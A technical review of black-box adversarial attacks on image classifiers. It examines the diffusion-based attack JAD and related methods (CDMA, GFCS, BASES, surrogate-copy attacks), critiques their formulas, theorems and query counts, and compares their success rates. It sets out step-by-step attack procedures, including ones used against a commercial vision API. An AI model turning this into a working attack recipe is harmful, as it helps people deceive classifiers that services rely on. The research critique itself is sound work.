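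z_t = √a·z_adv + √(1 − a)·n,

where a is between 0 and 1 and falls as the noise level t rises. The network's output n̂ is an estimate of n, and L_denoise is the average squared error of that estimate.

Suppose one value of the adversarial encoding is 2, the corresponding value for the clean image is 1.7, a is 0.64 and the noise is −0.5. The network receives 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 1.3. If it predicts the noise correctly, subtracting the scaled noise and rescaling gives (1.3 + 0.3)/0.8 = 2, which recovers the adversarial value without using the clean one.

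Li and colleagues say that this loss trains the generator to remove the adversarial change and recover the clean encoding. As printed, the loss trains it to do the reverse, which is more useful to an attacker because the generator learns what adversarial encodings look like.

However, JAD's printed formula also leaves the clean image out of the network's inputs, which are only z_t and t. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained JAD's main predecessor, the Conditional Diffusion Model Attack (CDMA), on similar pairs in *Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models*. CDMA gives its network the clean image at every step, so the network can learn which change belongs to which picture. In JAD, the picture is still visible in z_t at low noise levels, but little of it remains at high noise levels, where the network can learn only what adversarial images have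 in common.

Li and colleagues call their generator conditional, so their code may supply the clean encoding even though the formula omits it.

### Matching the generator's attention

The second term compares the joint map A_T with the generator's own attention map A_G:

L_attn = 1 − (A_G · A_T) / (‖A_G‖₂‖A_T‖₂).

The fraction is the cosine between the two maps, treated as vectors. It depends only on the relative sizes of the scores within each map, so doubling every score in A_G doesn't change it.

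For the joint map 0.75, 0.575, 0.25, 0.125, suppose the generator's map is 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5. The inner product is 0.75 + 0.2875 + 0 + 0.0625 = 1.1. The maps' lengths are 1.225 and 0.986, so the cosine is 1.1/1.207 = 0.911 and the loss is 0.089. Other maps would score as follows:

| Generator's attention map | Cosine loss |
|---|---|
| Same proportions as the joint map | 0 |
| Copy of the transformer's map | 0.041 |
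| Equal attention everywhere | 0.138 |
| Copy of the CNN's map | 0.139 |
| First patch only | 0.239 |

In this example, a generator that copies the transformer's map gets most of the way to matching the joint map, while one that copies the CNN's map does no better than one that treats every patch alike. Because the fusion rule favours vague maps and the cosine similarity between two non-negative maps is often high, a generator could reach a low loss without learning much about the CNN.

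The two maps also measure different things. A_G comes from the generator's last self-attention layer, which has no class token. Each head has a weight for every pair of positions. Li and colleagues say only that they aggregate across heads to form a single map, but they must also combine the positions. The weights that each position gives always sum to 1, so the map presumably uses the attention that each position receives.

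Even with a sensible choice, A_G shows where the generator gathers information while removing noise, not where it changes the image. A generator could attend heavily to the dog's face and use that information to alter the grass. Similarly, in the attention-transfer experiments in the previous section, students could copy a teacher's attention closely without acquiring its robustness.

### Placing the perturbation

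The third term is meant to deal with this by controlling where the change itself goes. Li and colleagues compute a map of |n̂ − n|, the error in the predicted noise at each position, and call it the perturbation map. They divide it by its total to get shares mᵢ, and do the same with the joint map to get shares pᵢ. The loss is

L_pert = 1 − Σᵢ mᵢpᵢ.

The paper describes the sum as the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a standard measure of overlap between two distributions. However, that coefficient is Σᵢ √(mᵢpᵢ), which equals 1 when the distributions are identical. Without the square root, the sum is largest when the other distribution puts all its weight on the joint map's highest point.

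The joint map in the example has shares of 0.441, 0.338, 0.147 and 0.074. The two versions of the loss favour different placements:

| Placement of the error | Loss as printed | Loss with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| Same shares as the joint map | 0.664 | 0 |
| First patch only | 0.559 | 0.336 |

The printed loss therefore favors a single peak, while the cosine loss gives a single peak the worst score in its table. The generator could satisfy both losses because they act on different maps, but they reward different degrees of concentration.

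The loss as printed hardly varies on a grid of realistic size. JAD builds on Stable Diffusion, a pre-trained image generator whose encoder turns a 224-pixel image into a 28-by-28 grid of 784 positions. Spreading the error evenly over these positions gives a loss of 1 − 1/784, or 0.9987. If the joint map's peak is three times its mean, putting all the error there lowers the loss only to 0.9962. The term can have little influence unless λ_pert is very large, and Li and colleagues do not give its value.

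A more basic problem is that the perturbation map measures prediction error, not the perturbation. In the one-value example, a prediction of −0.4 instead of −0.5 gives an error of 0.1. The calculation doesn't use the clean encoding, so the error would be the same whether the adversarial and clean encodings were identical or far apart. The denoising loss tries to remove this error everywhere, while L_pert pushes whatever remains towards the regions that matter, so the generator in effect learns to denoise slightly less well there. This might make the generated images vary more in those regions, but it does not steer them towards changes that fool a classifier.

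### The region loss

The last term is meant to leave unimportant regions alone. Li and colleagues define a mask W = 1 − A_T, which is high where attention is low, and penalise differences between the clean and adversarial encodings there:

L_reg = Σ W·|z_adv − z|.

The printed formula has M in place of W, although the surrounding text defines only W for this purpose. In the example, the four patches have W values of 0.25, 0.425, 0.75 and 0.875. If their encodings differ by 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.05 + 0.0425 + 0.225 + 0.0875 = 0.405.

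Training cannot reduce L_reg. Both encodings come from images prepared in advance and a pre-trained encoder, and training updates only the generator, so the gradient of L_reg with respect to the generator's parameters is zero and changing λ_reg makes no difference. If M instead meant the perturbation map from the previous loss, there would be a gradient, but the term would discourage prediction errors wherever the adversarial encoding differed most from the clean one, which is not its stated purpose.

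A small change would make the term work as described. The generator's noise prediction gives an estimate of the encoding without noise,

ẑ = (z_t − √(1 − a)·n̂) / √a,

and L_reg could compare ẑ with z instead. With a prediction of −0.4, the estimate in the one-value example is (1.3 + 0.24)/0.8 = 1.925, and the generator could bring it closer to the clean value of 1.7 by changing its prediction. The same estimate would give L_pert a real perturbation to measure, |ẑ − z|. It is possible that the code does something like this and the formulas are simply wrong. If the formulas are right, JAD learns how to change an image almost entirely from the adversarial pairs, through the denoising loss.

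It is also unclear whether an attack should spare the background. *Season* does nearly the opposite with fine detail, leaving high-frequency gradients at full strength in the 15% of pixels where the surrogate's loss is least sensitive and multiplying them by 0.7 everywhere else. Adding it to eight existing attacks on ResNet-50 raised the average success rate on eight targets by 6.6 percentage points.

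A broader test of *Season*, with five CNN surrogates, two attacks and two budgets, gave a mean gain of only 1.1 points, with results from −0.6 to +3.6. The method also separates coarse and fine changes, which could account for some of the gain. This is weak evidence for changing the background, but it suggests that concentrating every kind of change on the main object is not obviously the best choice.

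### The theorem about transfer

Li and colleagues support the design with two theorems. The first states that a perturbation from a generator trained on the joint map does at least as well as one trained on a single model's map. If P_C and P_V are the probabilities of fooling the CNN and the transformer, it claims that

P_C(joint) + P_V(joint) ≥ P_C(single) + P_V(single).

The paper concludes that joint guidance is strictly better, but the inequality allows a tie. A tie would occur whenever the two teachers had identical maps, since the joint map would then match them.

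The theorem's assumptions allow joint guidance to produce a worse result. Suppose a generator guided by the CNN's map fools the CNN 95% of the time and the transformer 40%, while the jointly guided generator fools each 65% of the time. The totals are 135 and 130 points, so the inequality fails, even though many attackers would prefer the more balanced attack. A proof that excludes this case would have to connect the attention map to the probability of misclassification, and the paper's proof does not.

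The proof assumes that the joint map finds places where the two models' loss gradients align. Its weighting and training loss also differ from those in JAD. The weighting uses each map's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values, which would give the CNN in the example a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.375. The loss is the squared distance between A_G and A_T, which, unlike the cosine loss, depends on their overall scale.

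The assumption about gradients is the most serious gap. In the earlier two-pixel example, the target's gradient was (0.03, 0.04) and surrogate B's was (0.04, −0.03). Dropping the signs gives a simple sensitivity map for each model. These maps have a cosine of 0.96, although the gradients have a cosine of zero. An attack on B with a maximum-norm budget of 8 levels would move the pixels by +8 and −8, which changes the target's loss by 8 × 0.03 − 8 × 0.04 = −0.08. The target would become slightly more confident in the correct label, even though both models are sensitive to both pixels.

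Real attention maps give even less information about direction, because neither Grad-CAM nor class-token attention is a gradient with respect to pixels. Chen and colleagues measured pixel gradients and found that they were most similar between similar architectures, that their similarity was very low between CNNs and transformers, and that surrogates' gradients sometimes point in opposing directions. Mahmood and colleagues' attack on a mixed defence also used attention, but it kept both models' loss gradients, so it retained the directions that JAD's joint map omits.

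*TRS* shows what a theorem about transfer has to include. It assumes that an attack already fools the surrogate with a known probability, and that neither model's loss gradient changes faster than a fixed rate as the image changes. For a targeted attack, the probability that the image also fools the target is then at least

C − k·√(2 − 2S),

where S is the lowest cosine between the two loss gradients over all inputs and labels. C and k depend on the budget and on properties of the models and the attack, such as error rates and smoothness. The square root is the distance between the gradients after scaling both to length 1. It is 0.28 for a cosine of 0.96 and 1.41 for perpendicular gradients.

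S is a worst case over every possible input, so the bound could easily fall below zero for a real CNN and transformer, in which case it guarantees nothing. Still, it depends on the quantity that determines whether a small change transfers. A similar theorem for JAD would need to show that training on the joint map produces changes that raise both losses.

Li and colleagues later acknowledge that attention guidance helps only when the guided regions closely match those the target model relies on, a condition their theorem does not include.

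### The theorem about what the generator learns

The second theorem is about the cosine loss. Its first claim is that if L_attn approaches zero, A_G comes to have the same proportions as A_T. This is correct and follows directly from the definition of a cosine.

The next claim is that the generator thereby learns the region important to both teachers. The proof divides A_T into a shared part, where both teachers' maps are above zero, and a remainder, where only one is. According to the proof, weighting by mean intensity ensures that the shared part always has at least as large a sum of squares as the remainder, but this is false. For example, if the CNN's map is 1, 0, 0, 0 and the transformer's is 0.2, 1, 1, 0, the weights are 0.3125 and 0.6875, and the joint map is 0.45, 0.6875, 0.6875, 0. Only the first patch is shared, and its square is 0.20, while the second and third patches have a combined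 sum of squares of 0.95.

Counting every score above zero is also a poor way to find shared regions, because a transformer's attention weights are never exactly zero. After rescaling, each layer's map is zero only at its lowest point, and a sum over several layers usually has no zeros. The "shared" region is then everywhere the CNN's map is above zero, regardless of where the transformer's attention is strongest.

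Matching A_T does not favour the shared part, even when that part is larger. A generator that matches the original example perfectly gives the last two patches 22% of its attention, as the joint map does, although the CNN attends to neither. The proof includes an equation in which the generator's attention reproduces the unshared part in proportion, but its conclusion is that the generator must align with the shared part.

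The final claim is that the size of the perturbation at each position is proportional to the generator's attention there. The proof introduces this as a property of the diffusion model, but self-attention only mixes information between positions, and later layers can use that information to change any position. L_pert, which was supposed to tie the perturbation to the attention map, does not appear in the theorem. JAD also uses no attention map once it starts attacking a target, and the search may then change any part of the image.

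## Generating candidate images and testing them with few queries

An attacker who can query the target can measure which changes raise the target's loss, or collect its answers and train a copy of it. The attacker can also prepare complete adversarial images in advance and query the target only to check them. JAD mainly takes this last approach, although Li and colleagues also describe it as searching for better images during the attack.

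### Searching with help from a surrogate

If the target returns a score for every class, an attacker can estimate its gradient using only queries. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly and queries the target, then lowers it and queries again, and the difference between the scores gives the slope for that value. Ma, Chen and Yong point out in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* that this takes two queries per pixel value. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so one complete gradient would take 301,056 queries, and an iterated attack needs several gradients.

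Practical attacks test only a few directions. SimBA, an attack from 2019, takes a step of fixed length along one direction, keeps it if the target's loss rises, and otherwise tries the opposite step. It needs fewer queries when the directions are good, and a surrogate model can supply good ones.

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, built a short algorithm on this idea called GFCS, for "Gradient First, Coimage Second". It measures progress by the runner-up class's score minus the top class's score, which becomes positive when the label changes. It works as follows:

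1. Pick a surrogate at random and compute the gradient of this margin at the current image, scaled to length 1.
2. Move the image a fixed distance along the gradient, bring it back within the perturbation budget if necessary, and query the target. If the target's margin has risen, keep the new image and start again.
3. If it has not, try the same step backwards.
4. If that fails too, go on to the next surrogate.
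5. When no surrogate's gradient helps, give every class a random weight between −1 and 1, and use the gradient of a surrogate's weighted class scores as the direction. Repeat with new weights until a step helps, then go back to the ordinary gradients.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the target's loss gradient was (0.03, 0.04). A step of 2 levels along surrogate A's gradient, (0.04, 0.03), changes the pixels by 1.6 and 1.2 and raises the target's loss by 0.096, so GFCS keeps it after one query. Surrogate B's gradient was (0.04, −0.03). A step along it in either direction leaves the target's loss unchanged, so GFCS uses two queries without making progress. A surrogate whose gradient pointed directly opposite the target's would be much more useful than B, because the backward step would raise the target's loss.

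The random directions in the last step all lie in the coimage, which is Lord and colleagues' term for the space of changes that affect the surrogate's scores. For Inception-v3 on ImageNet, the coimage has at most 1,000 dimensions, one per class, while the image has 268,203 values.

They attacked 2,000 images on each of three CNNs, with a Euclidean limit on the change and up to 10,000 queries per image. The single surrogate was ResNet-152, and the set of four contained other CNNs. These are the success rates with and without the random directions:

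| Target | One surrogate, gradients only | One surrogate, full GFCS | Four surrogates, gradients only | Four surrogates, full GFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.55% | 99.90% | 98.65% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.90% | 99.85% | 96.50% | 99.95% |
| Inception-v3 | 38.25% | 98.60% | 80.20% | 99.40% |

With one surrogate, the full method needed a median of 6 queries on VGG-16, 4 on ResNet-50 and 18 on Inception-v3. Lord and colleagues do not report means, which they consider unsuitable for such long-tailed counts. But most of the queries go to images in the tail. When an image needed the random directions, the method typically used about ten times as many queries on those directions as on the surrogates' gradients.

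The number of queries also depends heavily on an attack's settings. A rival method that uses only the random directions needed a median of 117 queries on VGG-16 with its default step size, but 15 with a step ten times as long. Some published differences between query attacks may therefore come from tuning.

Every surrogate and target in these tests was a CNN. Lord and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of network that respond too differently for this approach to work. CNNs and transformers are an obvious pair to try because their gradients have little in common. With one as the surrogate and the other as the target, GFCS would probably have to use its slow random directions more often.

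### Searching over the weights of an ensemble

GFCS changes an image in small steps and queries the target at each one, so most of its queries do not yet fool the target. BASES, the attack Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) introduce in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, sends a finished adversarial image with every query. It generates each image by running PGD on a weighted sum of up to 20 surrogates' losses, and searches only for better weights.

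The first image uses equal weights. If it fails, the attack picks one surrogate, raises its weight in one set and lowers it in another, and builds an image from each set. It queries the target with both images and keeps the weights that worked better. With three surrogates at 1/3 each and a step of 0.2, the two new sets are 0.44, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.17, 0.42, 0.42 after rescaling. Each update takes two queries, and the search has only 20 dimensions.

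In targeted attacks on VGG-19 with a perturbation budget of 16 levels, BASES succeeded on 95.9% of images with a mean of 3.0 queries, while GFCS succeeded on 89.1% with a mean of 101. Much of BASES's success comes from the ensemble alone, since the first image, with equal weights, succeeded 54% of the time. BASES also changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 images, using a mean of 2.9 queries and a budget of 12 levels. At the price Li, Ji and colleagues paid for the same service, the queries would cost less than half a cent per image.

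Saving queries this way requires more local computing. With 20 surrogates, each image took about 18 seconds to make on one graphics card, so a single update of the weights took over half a minute.

BASES needs class scores to choose between two sets of weights. For targets that return only a label, Cai and colleagues ran the search on VGG-19 as a stand-in, saved every image it produced and tried those images on the real target in order. This worked on almost every image for five CNNs. On the transformer ViT-L/16, the success rate rose from 18% to 63% as they tried more of the saved images. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a transformer, and the stand-in was a CNN, so the attack transferred less well to ViT-L/16, as is usual between architectures, and extra queries made up only part of the difference.

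### Training a copy of the target

Architecture matters less if the surrogate is trained on the target's outputs. But each training example requires a query, and a copy accurate on all kinds of images would need a great many queries. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) copy the target only in the neighbourhood of one image.

The attacker takes 10,000 random images, selects the 299 closest to the image under attack and queries the target for labels on all 300. The attacker then trains a small CNN, ResNet-18, to reproduce those labels, runs a momentum attack on this copy and sends the resulting image to the target. If the attack fails, the attacker adds that image to the training data with the target's label, retrains the copy and tries again.

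After each failure, the attack also shrinks its search region. The next image must stay within the original perturbation budget and within a set distance of the last failed image. That distance is r times the gap between the last two attempts, where r is slightly below 1, so successive attempts get closer together.

This shrinking leads to a guarantee. Suppose that for every training image, the copy agrees with the target and its top probability leads the runner-up by more than 2c. Suppose also that a change of size d in the maximum norm can move any of the copy's probabilities by at most γd. Then the attack finds an image that fools the target within about k rounds, where k is the first whole number for which

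ε · rᵏ ≤ c/γ.

If two consecutive attempts are less than c/γ apart, the copy's probabilities for them differ by less than c. That is too little to overturn a lead of 2c, so the copy gives both attempts the same label. This is the target's label for the earlier attempt, which the copy has already learned. Since the later attempt fools the copy, the label must be wrong. The target therefore mislabeled the earlier attempt, so the attack had already succeeded.

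The last part of the argument assumes that the attack on the copy succeeds in every round. After enough rounds, this can be true only if a fooling image exists within the budget, because the copy becomes reliable around the latest attempt just as the search region shrinks around that attempt. The guarantee therefore does not establish in advance that such an image exists. Chistyakova and Pautov point out that an attacker can check the assumption while the attack runs, and they list reducing its influence as future work.

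The number of rounds, k, can also be large. The experiments set ε to 0.125 and r to 0.99. If c were 0.1 and γ were 10, k would be 252, but only 200 of the 500 budgeted queries remain after the first copy. Setting r to 0.9 would reduce k to 24, but would shrink the search region much faster and make the copy harder to fool. The value of γ also has to cover every copy the attack will train, so nobody knows it beforehand.

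In practice the attack did better than this bound suggests. It fooled both ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B on all 100 ImageNet images tested, using a mean of about 488 queries. That mean includes queries made after the first success, when the attack uses its remaining budget to look for a closer image. Even so, every image takes at least 301 queries.

The perturbations were also large. The limit of 0.125 is about 32 levels out of 255, twice JAD's. In the label-only tests, the largest change to any value averaged 39 levels for ResNet-50 and 42 for ViT-B. Both exceed the limit, which should be impossible inside the stated search region. The method works against a transformer with a CNN copy, but these results do not show that it would under the usual perturbation limit.

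*Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024), from the same line of work, proposed an earlier method that also alternates between training a copy and attacking it, but without shrinking the search region. Its proof relies on the fact that any infinite sequence of points in a bounded region contains points that are arbitrarily close together. The proof therefore guarantees success after a finite number of rounds but gives no limit on that number.

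Ma, Chen and Yong do most of the training needed to imitate a target model before they query it. They attack many networks of their own, record the queries and answers, and use these records to train a network called the Simulator to adapt quickly to any new model. The training set holds 30,000 recorded attacks with 100 pairs of queries each, for a total of six million answers, none from the target.

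During the real attack, the target answers the first few pairs of queries and the Simulator adjusts to match its answers. After that, the Simulator answers most of the queries, and only an occasional pair goes to the target. If the target answered the first ten pairs and then every fifth pair, an attack of 100 pairs would need 56 queries to the target instead of 200.

### Sampling candidates with a diffusion model

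The Simulator still imitates the target. A generator can instead learn what successful adversarial images look like and produce new ones directly. According to *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, the main advantage of such methods is that they make an adversarial image in one pass, while an iterative attack has to compute many gradients for each image.

JAD and its predecessor CDMA use diffusion models as generators. Once trained to predict noise, such a model generates something new by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. If x is the current value of one pixel and n̂ is the predicted noise, the next value is

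(x − β·n̂/√(1 − a)) / √(1 − β) + σ·u,

where a is the share of the original signal's variance that remains at the current noise level, and β is the share of noise added in the corresponding training step. The last term adds back a small amount of fresh random noise, u, scaled by σ.

For the earlier value of 1.3, with a equal to 0.64, a predicted noise of −0.5 and β equal to 0.1, the first part of the formula gives about 1.46. With σ at 0.32, a random draw of 0.5 makes the next value 1.62, and a draw of −0.5 makes it 1.30. Over dozens of steps and thousands of values, such differences lead to different images, so an attacker can get a new candidate by running the model again.

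Liu and colleagues used three CNNs (VGG-13, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) to make the adversarial images in CDMA's training pairs. Once CDMA's model is trained, the attack draws random noise, runs the denoising steps with the clean image as a guide, limits the change in each pixel to the perturbation budget, and sends the result to the target. If the target still gives the correct label, the attack draws new noise and makes another image.

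The attack only requires checking whether the label has changed, so it works on targets that don't return scores. The random sampling also gives it an advantage over AdvGAN, an older generator that makes one fixed image for each input. AdvGAN was sometimes more successful on the first query, but CDMA's success rate kept rising with further queries.

With one sample per image and no feedback from the target, Liu and colleagues fooled the target over 80% of the time on average on CIFAR-10, and over 60% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The targets were all CNNs, mostly from the same families as the surrogates. These rates may also include images that the targets would have misclassified without the attack. The Tiny-ImageNet targets misclassified between 34% and 44% of unaltered test images, so if the test set included such images, the share fooled by the attack itself was much lower than 60%.

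A high success rate on the first query brings the mean down sharply. JAD's reported mean for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 is 2.18 queries. If 80% of images succeed on the first query, as with CDMA, the remaining 20% must average

(2.18 − 0.8 × 1) / 0.2 = 6.9 queries.

For 1,000 images, the easy 800 would need 800 queries and the other 200 would need 1,380. Direct search starts from the clean image every time, so it has to use queries on the easy images too.

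Resampling is less efficient on difficult images. If each sample had an 80% chance of success on every image, the mean would be 1.25 queries, and ten attempts would all fail on only about one image in ten million. CDMA's means on its four CIFAR-10 targets range from 1.63 to 5.31, and all 1,000 attempts fail on a few images in every thousand. Some images must therefore have a very low chance of success per sample, and CDMA cannot improve that chance because a failed query has no effect on the next sample.

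### JAD's generator

JAD works in a latent space, which is a space of compressed encodings. In the standard version of Stable Diffusion, each position in the 28-by-28 grid holds four values, so the encoding has 3,136 values, about one forty-eighth of the number in the image. A fixed decoder turns the encoding back into an image. Li and colleagues observed that adversarial and clean images look almost the same in pixel form but differ more clearly once encoded, which should make the difference easier to learn.

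The generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking stages to the enlarging ones. It has self-attention layers where the grid is smallest and at some intermediate stages. Its training starts from the pre-trained Stable Diffusion model.

The comparison between JAD's 50 diffusion steps and CDMA's 2,000 is unfair because Liu and colleagues used 2,000 steps only to train CDMA. They chose 50 for the attack after finding that more steps made little difference to the final success rate. Using fewer steps also doesn't shorten a training pass, because each update processes each image at just one noise level. JAD's savings in training more likely come from its smaller encodings and pre-trained starting point.

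The size of those savings is hard to establish. Liu and colleagues report training CDMA for 100 million epochs, or full passes through the training data. Li and colleagues measured 115 minutes per epoch on ImageNet and calculated that the training would take about 798,000 days, but the correct product is about eight million days. Nobody trained a network for that long, so the figure of 100 million epochs is almost certainly wrong and can't show how much computation CDMA's training requires. Li and colleagues give JAD's training length as 200 epochs in their settings but 100 in their discussion of ImageNet.

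### Three descriptions of JAD's attack

Li and colleagues describe what happens after training in three incompatible ways:

| Part of the paper | Surrogates used in the attack | Images sent to the target | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | None | One finished image | Label |
| Description of inference | None | Several candidates at every denoising step, then more in a final search | Class scores |
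| Printed algorithm | Yes | One per round | Label |

The attack in the problem statement is much like CDMA's. The generator turns a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass, without a surrogate classifier.

Li and colleagues describe an attack that, at inference, starts from random noise and creates several candidate encodings at each denoising step. It decodes them, sends them all to the target and continues with the one that has the highest loss. It then tries raising and lowering each channel of that encoding and keeps the change that increases the loss most. They say the attack uses only the target's decisions, but ranking candidates by loss requires scores.

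With 50 denoising steps and five candidates per step, this procedure would send the target model 250 images before the final search began. If each image counted as a query, a mean of 2.18 queries would require most attacks to succeed during the first step, when the candidates are still almost pure noise.

The printed algorithm instead adds random noise to the clean image's encoding and looks for a small change δ to it. In each round, it uses surrogates to decide how to update δ, decodes the result and queries the target once. Li and colleagues list the trained generator among the algorithm's inputs, but none of the steps use it. An attack that followed these steps exactly would be an ordinary transfer attack in latent space, and the attention maps that shaped the generator would not affect the outcome.

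It is also unclear how JAD enforces its perturbation budget. Li and colleagues apply the maximum-norm limit to changes in the encoding and say that this keeps the adversarial images within bounds. But a small change to one value of an encoding can alter many pixels by much more than 16 levels, and encoding and decoding alone changes an image slightly. CDMA avoids the problem by clipping the finished image. JAD's code may do the same, but the algorithm printed in the paper doesn't include this step.

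### Counting queries when there are several candidates

The different descriptions matter most for the query counts. Li and colleagues tested how the number of candidates affects an attack on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 images. With one candidate per round, the attack succeeded on 72.86% of images and took a mean of 10.73 queries. With five or ten candidates, it succeeded on 92.86%, and the mean fell to 5.82. They do not specify whether 5.82 is for five candidates or ten, but say going from five to ten made little difference. Both means cover only successful attacks.

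If each round of five candidates counts as one query, using five candidates raises the success rate but nearly triples the number of images sent to the target, from 10.73 to about 29 (5.82 queries of five images each). The limit of 1,000 queries would then allow 5,000 images. If each image counts as a separate query, using five candidates raises the success rate and also reduces the number of images sent, from 10.73 to 5.82.

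Li and colleagues say that they ranked the candidates by their loss on the target, so they must have sent it every candidate. They also report a median of 1 query in their main tests, which used five candidates. That median is impossible if the attack sent all five and counted each one, so either they counted rounds or the attack stopped mid-round once a candidate succeeded. However, the printed algorithm compares possible changes on surrogates and sends the target only one image per round. It is unclear from the paper which count is correct.

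All 29 images would count for a service that charges per image or watches for repeated near-copies. That is still far fewer than the hundreds that many direct searches need. But CDMA counts every image it sends, and its mean query counts are also below ten, so a factor of five would be enough to reverse a comparison between the two methods.

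## Measured success rates, query counts and the part attention plays

Li and colleagues tested JAD on six networks not used in its training: the CNNs ResNet-50, DenseNet-169 and Inception-v3, and the transformers Swin-T, ViT-S and DeiT-B. Each attack had a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a limit of 1,000 queries per image. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet.

They compared JAD with CDMA and with three attacks that rely more on search. RayS needs only the target's labels and no surrogate. It searches a discrete set of directions for one along which the label changes after a short distance. MCG-Attack uses both a surrogate and queries. ADBA, another label-only attack, usually needed fewer queries than RayS but had a lower success rate in 16 of the 18 untargeted tests, so the tables below leave it out.

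### Untargeted attacks

The table gives the mean success rate over the three targets in each family, with the mean number of queries in brackets. Both are calculated from the results for the individual targets.

| Images and targets | RayS | MCG-Attack | CDMA | JAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNNs | 93.6% (302) | 96.2% (53) | 99.5% (4.7) | 99.2% (4.5) |
| CIFAR-10, transformers | 94.4% (313) | 74.2% (178) | 92.2% (10.2) | 95.3% (9.2) |
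| CIFAR-100, CNNs | 94.7% (214) | 93.9% (115) | 98.6% (7.1) | 97.7% (2.4) |
| CIFAR-100, transformers | 92.5% (243) | 82.9% (103) | 92.5% (22.7) | 95.0% (8.9) |
| ImageNet, CNNs | 92.8% (270) | 94.4% (56) | no result | 98.5% (3.3) |
| ImageNet, transformers | 87.7% (432) | 81.2% (129) | no result | 96.3% (11.2) |

On CIFAR-10, RayS succeeded about as often on the transformers as on the CNNs, so these transformers are not harder to fool when an attack uses no surrogate. MCG-Attack and CDMA, which both used the CNN VGG-16 as their surrogate, had success rates 22 and 7 percentage points lower on the transformers than on the CNNs. JAD's success rate was only 4 points lower. On CIFAR-100, the drop was 6 points for CDMA and 3 for JAD. JAD's advantage over CDMA in success rate comes entirely from the transformers, since CDMA was slightly ahead on the CNNs in both datasets.

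JAD did not always have the highest success rate. Against ViT-S on CIFAR-10, RayS succeeded on 97.56% of images and JAD on 95.24%, but RayS needed a mean of 310 queries, compared with 9 for JAD. The paper leaves unclear whether each JAD query is a round of five candidate images. Even if it is, JAD sent a mean of about 45 images, far fewer than RayS.

Li and colleagues list a success rate of 95.39% and a mean of 173.39 queries for MCG-Attack on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100. These figures look doubtful because Liu and colleagues had already published the same two figures for a different attack, NPAttack, in their paper on CDMA. That paper lists 98.82% and 71.66 queries for MCG-Attack. If this is a copying error, MCG-Attack's mean of 115 queries in the table should be about 81.

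JAD's result on DeiT-B with ImageNet is also odd, with a success rate of 97.19% and a mean of 1.00 query. Taken literally, these figures mean that practically every successful attack worked on the first query, and that all 1,000 queries failed on the remaining 2.81% of images. On ViT-S the mean was 15.76, so some attacks there succeeded on later queries.

### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks separate the methods more clearly. These are the mean success rates:

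| Images and targets | RayS | MCG-Attack | CDMA | JAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNNs | 8.9% | 69.1% | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10, transformers | 5.0% | 18.6% | 68.8% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100, CNNs | 12.1% | 58.6% | 55.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100, transformers | 5.8% | 11.8% | 48.8% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CNNs | 10.3% | 13.2% | no result | 93.7% |
| ImageNet, transformers | 3.3% | 4.2% | no result | 51.0% |

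JAD has the highest success rate in every row, but on ImageNet its rates again differ widely between architectures. It succeeded on about 94% of images for each CNN, 57.14% for Swin-T, 48.72% for ViT-S and 47.06% for DeiT-B. DeiT-B has the same layer design as ViT-Base, the transformer that helped to train JAD. The two differ mainly in how they were trained, so a teacher with the target's architecture is evidently not enough for a reliable targeted attack.

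JAD does better on the ImageNet CNNs than on the CIFAR-10 ones, which is surprising because ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image and CIFAR-10 has nine. Part of the reason may be that larger images give an attacker more pixels to change. The choice of target label also matters, since the attacked model's second-ranked label is much easier to reach than a random one. Li and colleagues do not specify which labels they targeted.

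The paper doesn't give a sample size for these tests either. As percentages with two decimals, the three ImageNet success rates for transformers match 4/7, 19/39 and 8/17. Only about one in twenty such percentages matches a fraction with a denominator of 39 or less, so three matches suggest small samples. If the mean query counts cover only successful attacks, they rule out the smallest samples but are consistent with 12 successes in 21 images for Swin-T and 24 in 51 for DeiT-B. With 21 images, the 95% confidence interval for Swin-T runs from about 37% to 76%. The gap between CNNs and transformers is probably real, but the ranking of the three transformers is unreliable.

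Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, JAD averaged 2.41 queries for targeted attacks and 3.29 for untargeted attacks. The targeted average can be lower because it excludes failed attacks, while all the untargeted attacks succeeded.

### How much CDMA had already saved

Most of the reduction in queries came before JAD, with CDMA. On CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks averaged 307.5 queries with RayS, 7.5 with CDMA and 6.9 with JAD across all six targets, so CDMA accounts for 300 of the 301 queries saved. On CIFAR-100, the means were 228.2, 14.9 and 5.6, and CDMA accounts for 213 of the 223 saved. JAD still used 62% fewer queries than CDMA on CIFAR-100.

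The size of the first step depends on which search attack is the baseline. Liu and colleagues also tested GFCS, the surrogate-guided search, which JAD's comparison leaves out. On ResNet-50 with Tiny-ImageNet, RayS took a mean of 108 queries, GFCS 36 and CDMA 5.5, and all three succeeded on about 99% of images or more. On CIFAR-10, GFCS took 10.4 queries and CDMA 3.2. However, GFCS's query counts are identical on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for all four targets, so one set is probably a copying error.

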